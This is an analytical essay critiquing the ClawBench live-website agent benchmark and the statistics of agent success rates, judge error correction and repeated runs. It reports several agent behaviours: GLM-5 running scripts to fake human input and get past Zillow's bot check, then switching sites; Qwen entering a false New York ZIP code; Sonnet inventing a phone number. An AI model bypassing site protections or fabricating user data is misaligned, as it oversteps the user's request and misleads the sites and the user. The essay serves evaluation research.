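Other models failed by carrying on too long. Sonnet made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. Gemini 3 Flash ran out of time on the Doodle task after sending more than 100 invalid commands, each with the word "Inner" added to the name of a page element.

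Sonnet cost $7.51 per task, or about $22.50 for each pass. GLM-5 cost $0.64 per task, or about $2.65 for each pass.

### Two orders that never went through

In the DoorDash task, Sonnet had to order McDonald's food with the fastest delivery. It found the restaurant, opened the lunch menu, and added a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets to the cart. It concluded that "Both items are correct" and went to checkout, but it never selected the fastest delivery or submitted a valid order. The request that the benchmark checks for lacked the cart's ID, a required field.

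ClawBench presents this as a case of an agent wrongly believing that an order existed, and failing the run was correct. However, the missing field is less conclusive than it sounds, because the error message appears to come from the benchmark's own template and so doesn't show how DoorDash responded. The request was also called "dropoffOptions", which sounds more like a query about delivery choices than an order.

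The paper is inconsistent about what the customer wanted. The order is one 20-piece box in the case study, but according to a list of failures, Sonnet should have bought two 10-piece boxes. If the list is right, the agent also chose the wrong product.

The second case shows how a check on the request alone can give a false pass. Sonnet had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the skincare shop Soko Glam. It added a $21 cleanser and a $25 serum to the cart, opened the checkout, and filled in an email address and name. The recording stops 173 seconds into the run, while Sonnet is typing the street address.

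By then, the shop's checkout software, Shopify, had sent a preliminary request with the address, city and phone number still blank. That request matched the template, so a check that looked only for a match would have passed the run, although the agent hadn't finished the form or pressed the button. The judge failed the run after comparing it with the person's.

The researchers attribute the failure to the agent, which they say did all the preparation but never committed to the purchase. But the benchmark may be to blame. It shuts down the agent when a request matches, so the preliminary request probably ended the run. The time limits can't have ended it, since the shorter one requires five minutes of inactivity and the whole run took less than three. The agent is also unlikely to have chosen to stop halfway through an address. A crash could have ended the run, but in either case it should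 be repeated, not counted as a failure.

This affects one of the study's main findings. Of the 26 Sonnet failures the researchers examined, seven, including the Soko Glam run, stopped just before the final submission. They call the wider pattern "last-mile hesitation": agents complete the forms but don't press the final button. Each run has a recorded reason for ending, so anyone with the recordings could check how many of these agents hesitated and how many the software stopped.

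### Passes without a blocked request

A run can pass without triggering the block. The judge's instructions cover several obstacles:

| What stops the agent | Verdict if everything before it was correct |
|---|---|
| The software blocks the final request | Pass |
| The site requires phone verification | Pass |
| The site rejects the fake credit card after the agent tries to pay | Pass |
| The agent can't solve a CAPTCHA | Fail |

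An agent can pass without pressing the submit button if the page shows that a phone number is required and the agent understands this. This is a reasonable way to avoid penalizing agents for lacking a phone, but such a pass covers only the steps before verification. The rule also seems inconsistent with the decision to exclude tasks that require a phone code.

The published figures suggest that passes without a blocked request are common. The eight success rates imply 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but the software blocked a final request in only 111 runs. Even if every one of those 111 runs passed, the other passes would number

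215 − 111 = 104,

or 48% of the total. The real share must be higher if any run with a blocked request failed, as the Soko Glam run apparently did.

Counting by task gives a similar result. For 85 tasks, at least one model passed, but the 111 blocked requests came from only 35 tasks. So on at least 50 tasks, a model passed even though the software never blocked a final request from any model.

The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the guide to *ClawBench* partly does. On tasks that require payment, the template is a placeholder that can't match any request, and the judge decides from the recording alone. At least 37 of the 153 tasks now have this placeholder. The DoorDash task is one of them, but its case study describes a check on a particular request, so some of these tasks may have had a working template when the researchers ran the models.

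In one placeholder task, the agent must order one Pad Thai from Uber Eats with the note "no peanuts". The judge checks that the agent reached the last step of the checkout with one Pad Thai, the right address and the note. The recording can support all these findings, but judging from it is closer to the screenshot-based judging in Online-Mind2Web than to checking the submitted order.

The placeholder also changes what keeps the test safe. The guide says that the software blocks the Uber Eats order, which conflicts with its statement that the template can't match anything and that such runs continue until time runs out. If the template never matches, only the fake card prevents a purchase. The card should stop most purchases, but not an order that the customer can pay for on collection.

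The paper reports that the software blocked the final request in 100% of human runs across all 153 tasks. Its appendix claims only that the software blocked every listed request that a human run reached, which is easier to reconcile with the placeholders.

Blocking may also have failed in some runs. Qwen 3.5 passed a task that involved requesting car insurance quotes from Insurify, and the judge noted that the model had reached the results page. The model could hardly have reached that page if the software had blocked the request for quotes and ended the run.

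The result of the Insurify run might not have helped the user, either. Alex Green lives in Toronto, and the site rejected the Canadian postal code, so Qwen entered 10001, a New York ZIP code, and carried on. The researchers praise this as recovering from an obstacle, but quotes for a driver in New York are of little use to someone in Toronto. In another run that the judge passed, Sonnet gave the charity Make-A-Wish an invented phone number. Both forms were complete, but a user would probably have preferred the agent to stop and ask.

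### The stricter rule in the second version

The project has since released 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms and changed the rule for passing. According to the leaderboard for *ClawBench*, the software must first block a request from the agent that matches the template, and a judge must then find that the request's contents fulfill the instruction. An agent that submits an order with the wrong delivery address should fail at the second step.

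The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, applies two standards. The lenient one passes a request unless something in it contradicts the instruction, while the strict one fails ambiguous requests.

| Model, with Hermes | Matching request | Lenient pass | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

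Opus passed 58 tasks under the lenient standard and 32 under the strict one. In the 26 tasks that passed only the lenient standard, the request neither contradicted the instruction nor clearly fulfilled it, possibly because websites often refer to products by internal codes. A judge that sees "item 48213" can't tell whether it is the right cleanser. The recording might identify the product, but the judge looks mainly at the request in this step.

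Because of these ambiguous requests, the headline score depends heavily on which standard the project chooses. In mid-May 2026, the project reported a score of 18.5% for GLM-5.1. Later that month it adopted the lenient judge, and the score rose to 34.6%, although the share of matching requests stayed at 48.5%.

The new rule keeps agents from passing without a blocked request, but it can fail an agent that the old rule would have passed, such as one that stops at phone verification. An agent that books through a different form may also send a valid request that doesn't match the template. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

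The agent software still affects the results. GLM-5.1 passed 45 of the new tasks with Hermes and none with OpenClaw, which looks more like a technical fault than a difference in ability.

### A judge and reviewers with no passes in common

To test the original judge, people reviewed all 153 runs by Sonnet and all 153 by GPT-5.4. The paper reports 84.97% to 93.46% agreement between the judge and the reviewers. The published success rates let readers calculate how many runs both the judge and the reviewers passed.

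Let J be the number of runs the judge passed, H the number people passed, D the number of disagreements and B the number both passed. Every disagreement is a run that only one side passed, so

D = (J − B) + (H − B), which gives B = (J + H − D) / 2.

For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs, people passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. B is therefore (10 + 13 − 23) / 2 = 0.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
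|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 47 | 0 |
| Only the judge passed | 4 | 10 |
| Only people passed | 6 | 13 |
| Both failed | 96 | 130 |
| Raw agreement | 93.46% | 84.97% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | −0.08 |

The judge did well on Sonnet's runs. People confirmed 92% of its passes, and it passed 89% of the runs they considered successful. On GPT-5.4's runs, people rejected every pass the judge gave, and the judge missed every run they considered successful. Kappa is slightly negative for these runs, meaning the judge and people agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. A judge that failed every GPT-5.4 run would have agreed with people 91.5% of the time.

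The success rates hide the problem because they differ by only two percentage points, 6.5% from the judge and 8.5% from people.

It would be strange for a judge to be this good on one model's runs and useless on another's. If the judge's and the humans' verdicts on GPT-5.4 were unrelated, there would be about a 40% chance of no shared passes. Possible explanations include a data mix-up, such as matching the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on different runs, or a misprint in one of the percentages. In either case, the judge may be better than the figures imply, but the published audit isn't evidence that it works on GPT-5.4.

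The way the researchers tuned the judge might also have contributed. They compared its verdicts with human ones on a separate set of runs, rewrote its instructions until it matched the human verdict on each disputed run, and then retested it on the whole set. They don't report the set's size or which models it included, so the instructions may suit some agents' runs better than others.

The main text refers readers to an appendix for a broader audit of four models, but that appendix contains only the safety checks. The other six models' scores therefore have no published human comparison. Since the recordings are public, reviewing the 23 disputed GPT-5.4 runs again would be an easy way to find out what went wrong.

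### When the website stops the agent

In a task to apply for an apartment through Zillow, GLM-5 never reached a form. The site required it to press and hold a button to confirm it was human. GLM-5 recognized the check as bot protection, tried to hold the button, and then ran code that imitated touches and mouse clicks. When none of this worked, it moved to another rental website, where it typed a search and stopped.

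The agent was wrong to leave Zillow, because the user had asked it to apply there. But an agent that had stayed and accurately reported the obstacle would also have failed. The run shows that GLM-5 couldn't get past Zillow's bot protection, but not whether it could have completed the application.

de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a failure on a live site combines what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow or didn't state. They checked the home pages of 555 merchant sites with two automated visitors that identified themselves, and neither could read the page at 105 of them. The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. These figures don't translate directly into failures on ClawBench, whose agents may not identify themselves in the same way, but they suggest that shopping and travel scores depend a lot on which sites the designers choose.

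A site can also let an agent in but omit information it needs. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that one resort's page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge, but gave no information about tax. An agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell from that page whether the stay was affordable.

Bot protection appeared in eight of the 26 Sonnet failures that the researchers examined, more often than any other problem. If the same share applied to all 102 of Sonnet's failures, about 31 runs would have met a bot barrier, and its success rate on the remaining 122 runs would be about 42% instead of 33%. This estimate is rough because the 26 runs may not be typical.

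In a breakdown covering six of the models, they passed one of 48 attempts at job applications. Indeed and ZipRecruiter both blocked agents, so the result doesn't measure how well the models fill in application forms.

Websites can also use an agent's behavior to detect and block it. The agents in the study left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and produced no mouse movement. The same model might get further on the same site with different agent software. Some models have also solved some CAPTCHAs.

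Counting a blocked run as a failure makes sense for someone deciding whether to delegate an errand today, but less sense for comparing how well models use websites. The errand goes undone whether the agent is blocked or makes a mistake, but only the mistake reflects the model's ability. A separate count of blocked runs would serve both purposes.

It would also remove an incentive for agents to try to solve CAPTCHAs. The judge's instructions require them to try, so an agent that respects a site's attempt to keep bots out fails, even though the researchers say that their materials aren't meant for bypassing anti-bot systems.

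The rules on agents' access to websites are also unsettled. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that in August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts. If more sites admit or exclude agents, scores could change even if the models don't.

### Realism without a completed order

ClawBench accepts these difficulties in order to test on real websites instead of self-hosted copies. Because it covers 144 platforms, developers can't tune an agent to a handful of sites. It acknowledges that nobody can repeat a run exactly on a site that keeps changing, and provides the recordings so that others can at least check the original verdict.

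The runs support the argument for realism. Insurify rejected a Canadian postal code, an obstacle that someone building an imitation insurance site might never include. GPT-5.4 wrote about a dozen scripts to try to get around Doodle's calendar before giving up. A person completing the same set of tasks took a median of 266 seconds per task, so most were not especially long or difficult for people.

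Reasonable evidence also suggests that the tests did little harm. The researchers examined 177,687 other requests of the kinds that can change data on a server. Nearly all were for advertising, tracking, security challenges or loading data. Only 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". The researchers inspected these manually and found none that made an irreversible change. However, the agents created real accounts under an invented name, and the researchers warn others against high volumes of automated traffic.

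Unlike the bank transfer in the scam trial, a blocked request doesn't show whether the server would have accepted it. The agent also never has to handle an error message, a second confirmation page or a security code from the bank.

Comparing the agent's request with the person's doesn't show whether the server would accept either one, because the software blocks both. A match shows only that the agent asked for the same thing as the person.

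The researchers could test a small sample of harmless requests by letting them through. They could create Doodle polls that invite only their own test accounts, check that the polls exist and then delete them. The share of apparently correct requests that the site accepted would show how reliably a blocked request that looks correct indicates success, at least for tasks of that kind. It would be a poor guide to purchases, where a card payment can fail after the shop has accepted the order.

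## How many trials a success rate needs

Fang and colleagues confirmed one bank transfer in five runs of their telephone scam trial. That is enough to show that the agent can move money out of a real bank account, but not that it succeeds 20% of the time, because one success in five runs is consistent with a very wide range of rates.

An agent with a true success rate of 20% has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing five runs in a row, so researchers who run it only five times might wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. For a true rate θ, the chance of five straight failures is (1 − θ)^5, which stays above 5% until θ reaches about 45%. Zero successes in five runs therefore still allow a rate of up to about 45% (a one-sided 95% bound). Ruling out rates above 10% at the same confidence level would take 29 failures in a row.

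Agents can also complete ordinary web tasks once without completing them reliably. *ReUseIt* (2025) tested agents on six such tasks, including searches for flights and housing. Each task succeeded at least once, but the average success rate was low. Whether a single success or the rate matters more depends on the situation. A single successful scam call should worry a bank, because a scammer can keep dialing. Someone who trusts an agent to make one rent payment needs to know the success rate.

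### An interval for five runs

The textbook 95% interval for a success rate is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of successes and n is the number of runs. It works badly for small samples. For one success in five, it runs from −15% to 55%. For zero in five, it has no width, even though five failures don't prove that the agent never succeeds.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by asking which true rates could plausibly have produced the result. It keeps every θ for which

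|p − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For one success in five, p is 0.2 and the formula gives (0.584 ± 0.520)/1.768, or about 4% to 62%.

| Result | Observed rate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% |
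| 1 of 5 (bank transfer, gift card) | 20% | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% |
| 2 of 5 (crypto transfer, Instagram) | 40% | −3% to 83% | 12% to 77% |
| 3 of 5 (Gmail) | 60% | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
| 9 of 25 (all scenarios) | 36% | 17% to 55% | 20% to 55% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true rate by simulating 80,000 sets of test results with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one stayed close to 95% at all sizes. An "exact" method from 1934 contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but its intervals are wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) repeated the comparison on simulated and real test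 results and also recommended the Wilson interval for pass or fail data.

A better formula can't make up for too few runs, though. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 400.

### Telling 20% from 60%

The agent logged in to Gmail in three of five runs and completed the bank transfer in one of five. This difference is weak evidence that the transfer is harder. The four successes could fall among the ten runs in 210 ways, and in 110 of those, one scenario gets at least two more successes than the other. If the scenarios were equally hard, a gap at least this large would occur 52% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.52).

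To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates a and b, researchers need roughly this many runs per group:

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here m is the average of a and b. For 20% against 60%, n is 22.3, which rounds up to 23 runs each. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples and would need about 28. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more runs, nearly 300 each for 20% against 30%.

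Running twenty-three bank transfers would have been feasible. If every run had cost as much and lasted as long as the successful one, the total would have been about $58 in model fees and 70 minutes on the phone.

### What the pooled rate means

Nine successes in 25 runs give a rate of 36%, with a narrower interval of 20% to 55%. But that rate is the agent's average over five scenarios in equal proportions, so a bank that wants to know its own exposure still has only five relevant runs.

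The average success rate also depends on how often each scenario occurs. If 80% of real calls aimed at bank transfers and the other four scenarios shared the rest equally, the observed rates would average 24%. Pooling the scenarios would be harmless if all five had the same true success rate. The counts don't rule that out, but it seems unlikely because a Gmail login took five actions and a bank transfer took 26.

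The pooled interval also doesn't apply to telephone scams in general. The sample for that question is the five scenarios the researchers picked from an official list, and more runs of the same five wouldn't enlarge it.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

Benchmarks usually run many tasks once each, the opposite of the scam trial. In *ClawBench*, which uses live websites and blocks the final request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 51 of 153 tasks, or 33%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 26% to 41%. Qwen 3.5 passed 40. If the two models were equally good and their results were independent, a gap of at least 11 tasks would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

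The category scores support almost no conclusions. Sonnet passed three of the six Finance tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed none. The interval for Sonnet's success rate is 19% to 81%, and the interval for GPT-5.4's is 0% to 39%. With so few tasks, even the difference between 50% and 0% has a p-value of 0.18 on Fisher's exact test.

The meaning of an interval like 26% to 41% depends on which sources of chance it accounts for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Luck in individual runs adds uncertainty to estimates of both, while luck in which tasks the designers chose adds uncertainty only to estimates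 of generalized accuracy.

The two kinds of luck add up neatly. Let θ_i be the agent's true success rate on task i, and θ the average over all tasks. Then

θ(1 − θ) = average of θ_i(1 − θ_i) + variance of θ_i.

The first term on the right is variation between runs of the same task. It would be zero if the agent either always passed or always failed each task, and repeating the benchmark would then give the same score. The second term is variation between tasks, which would be zero if all tasks were equally hard. Dividing the total by the number of tasks gives the variance of a score from one run per task.

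Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs, though for coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

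One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repetitions. The formula above gives a total standard deviation of √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Squaring both figures shows that about half the variance came from differences between runs and half from differences between tasks. In a different comparison, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 agent configurations five times each and found that about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration.

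Repeating the benchmark reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. Nine repetitions would cut the standard deviation of DeepSWE-preview's score on the benchmark itself from 1.5 points to 0.5. When the score is used to estimate success on similar tasks in general, the standard deviation would fall only from 2.1 points to 1.6, and reducing it further would require new tasks.

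Always choosing the model's most probable next word doesn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remain. In one pair of runs with this setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model put its code in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it succeeded.

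Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine repetitions of the benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points and apply only to the same 500 tasks. Results for web agents may vary more because live pages also change between runs. At $7.51 a task, one pass of ClawBench with Sonnet costs about $1,150, and nine cost more than $10,000. The ClawBench team cites cost as the reason it ran few repeated trials.

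Ambiguous instructions can also make results vary, because an agent that guesses what the user meant may guess differently on the next run. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated desktop tasks from OSWorld and found that reliability depended on both how the task was specified and how the agent's behavior varied.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

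When two agents attempt the same tasks, researchers can compare them task by task, which removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty. Only the tasks that one agent completes and the other fails provide evidence about which agent is better.

In Gan and colleagues' WebArena-Lite review, GPT-5.5 was allowed up to 25 actions. It completed 20 tasks only when it had written guides and 14 only when it didn't, and the other 131 tasks came out the same. If the guides made no difference, each of the 34 changed tasks would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would occur 39% of the time.

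The six-task difference has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points if the results are treated as two separate groups of 165, but only 3.5 points if they are paired by task. With pairing, the 95% interval for the effect of the guides runs from about 3 points worse to 11 points better. If the true split among changed tasks were 20 to 14, a study would need about 250 changed tasks, or about 1,200 tasks in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

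For the 15-action limit, Gan and colleagues report eight gains and five losses across all 165 tasks, with a p-value of 0.549. That p-value fits the seven gains and four losses among the 143 tasks that had a guide. For all 165 tasks, it should be 0.58, which doesn't change the conclusion.

In a paired comparison, repeated runs of a task don't count as additional tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on average across a family of five tasks. Its lead of 0.300 on one task added 0.060 to that average, so the trailing configuration did slightly better on the other four combined. After running everything three times, the researcher averaged the three scores for each task and compared five pairs. Counting 15 pairs would have treated three attempts at one unusual task as independent evidence about tasks in general.

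### Runs that share an account

Every formula so far assumes that one run's result doesn't affect another's. On a single live account, this is often false. A transfer may save the payee, which makes the next transfer easier. The bank may remember the browser and stop asking for a code. It may also lock the account after a series of odd logins, and then all later runs fail. The person on the phone may pronounce the password more clearly in later runs.

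Self-hosted sites can have the same problem when researchers don't reset them between runs. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports that six of its successes on web tasks came from changes that had accumulated on the site. Counting them as failures reversed one of the study's conclusions.

A standard correction estimates how many independent runs the data are worth. If the results of any two runs have correlation ρ, n runs carry about as much information about the rate as

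n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 25 runs are worth about seven. Researchers seldom know ρ, so prevention is better: reset the account, use several accounts, spread the runs over different days, and alternate between agents so that a bad afternoon at the bank affects them equally.

Related tasks cause the same problem. Many of WebArena's tasks share a template, and an agent that can do one version of a task can probably do the others. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for grouped questions still gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups came close to the intended 95% coverage.

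### The chance that every run succeeds

A company that handles the same kind of refund every day may care less about an agent's average success rate than about whether it succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced *pass^k* to measure this. *Pass^k* is the chance that all of k runs at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs at a task has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of succeeding five times in a row.

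If a task has c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. For six successes in eight runs and k = 3, it is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed 75% would give 42%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.)

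Because pass^k requires success on all k trials of the same task, it depends on how success is spread over tasks. An agent that always completes 80% of tasks and never completes the rest has an 80% success rate and a pass^5 of 80%. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task has the same success rate but a pass^5 of 33%.

Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%. DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, where equally hard tasks would have given 0.5%. Its chance of at least one success in five runs was 52.9%, compared with 88% for equally hard tasks. So it nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved many others.

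Pass^5 is the wrong measure for someone with five different errands. If the errands are drawn at random from the benchmark's tasks, the agent's chance of completing all five is its average success rate to the fifth power, however unevenly its successes are spread across tasks. For DeepSWE-preview, that chance is 0.5%.

Three runs are enough to reveal serious inconsistency. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimization problems, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 all three times. On an expense claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Opus and Qwen models both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen couldn't repeat its best score. Doubao scored 0.10 every time, which looks more like a fixed inability than bad luck.

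A high measured pass^k also requires an accurate evaluator. If an agent always succeeds but the evaluator randomly marks 5% of its successes as failures, the measured pass^5 is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

### Why more runs don't fix a faulty evaluator

A run can earn a pass in two ways. Either the agent does the task and the evaluator recognizes it, or the agent fails and the evaluator passes it anyway. Let θ be the true success rate, r the evaluator's recall (also called sensitivity) and s its *specificity*, the share of real failures that it fails. The share of runs that pass is then

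p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ) = (1 − s) + (r + s − 1)θ.

As the number of runs grows, the score settles on p instead of θ. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula again:

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

On Sonnet's runs, ClawBench's judge passed 47 of the 53 that human reviewers marked as successes and failed 96 of the 100 they marked as failures, so r is 0.887 and s is 0.96. If the judge passes 400 of 1,000 new runs and makes errors at the same rates, the corrected success rate is (0.40 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.887 + 0.96 − 1), or about 42.5%.

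An evaluator's errors can raise or lower an agent's score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the score is too high when the true success rate θ is below (1 − s)/(2 − r − s) and too low when it is above. For this judge, the crossover is at about 26%, and a true gap of 10 points between two agents shrinks to about 8.5 in their scores.

The same paper gives the variance of the corrected rate:

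[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of real failures and real successes in the human-labeled sample, 100 and 53. Only the first term shrinks when researchers add runs. With 1,000 runs, the corrected rate has a margin of about 6.2 percentage points, or an interval of roughly 36% to 49%. Even with unlimited runs, the margin would be 5.0 points. Another 1,000 runs would reduce it to 5.6 points, but human labels for another 100 successful runs would reduce it to 5.1. The uncorrected interval, 37% to 43%, looks more precise only because it ignores the checker's errors.

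The correction is unreliable when r + s − 1 is small, because dividing by it magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and applying them to another. On biology questions, one judge had an r + s − 1 of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In Fiedler's tests, sharing error rates between models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

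ClawBench's published figures show two ways the correction can fail. Correcting GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% with the judge's error rates on Sonnet's runs gives 3.0%, which is further from the human reviewers' 8.5% than the uncorrected score. The judge's error rates on GPT-5.4's own runs can't be used either, because the judge and the reviewers passed none of the same runs, which makes r + s − 1 slightly negative. With those rates, a new score of 10% would be corrected to −40%.

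Low recall is especially dangerous when a judge is looking for rare faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions and recognized only about 20% of the known kinds of problem. If such a judge never raises a false alarm, a reported fault rate of 2% means a true rate of about 10%. A reported rate of zero is very weak evidence that faults are absent, and the paper argues that only independent human review can put a limit on the true rate.

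The human or scripted labels used to measure r and s can also be wrong. On OSWorld tasks, the judge in *VeriCUA* passed 28 runs that the official script failed, and the agent had succeeded in about 18 of them. A correction based on the script's labels would have subtracted those successes from the agent's score.
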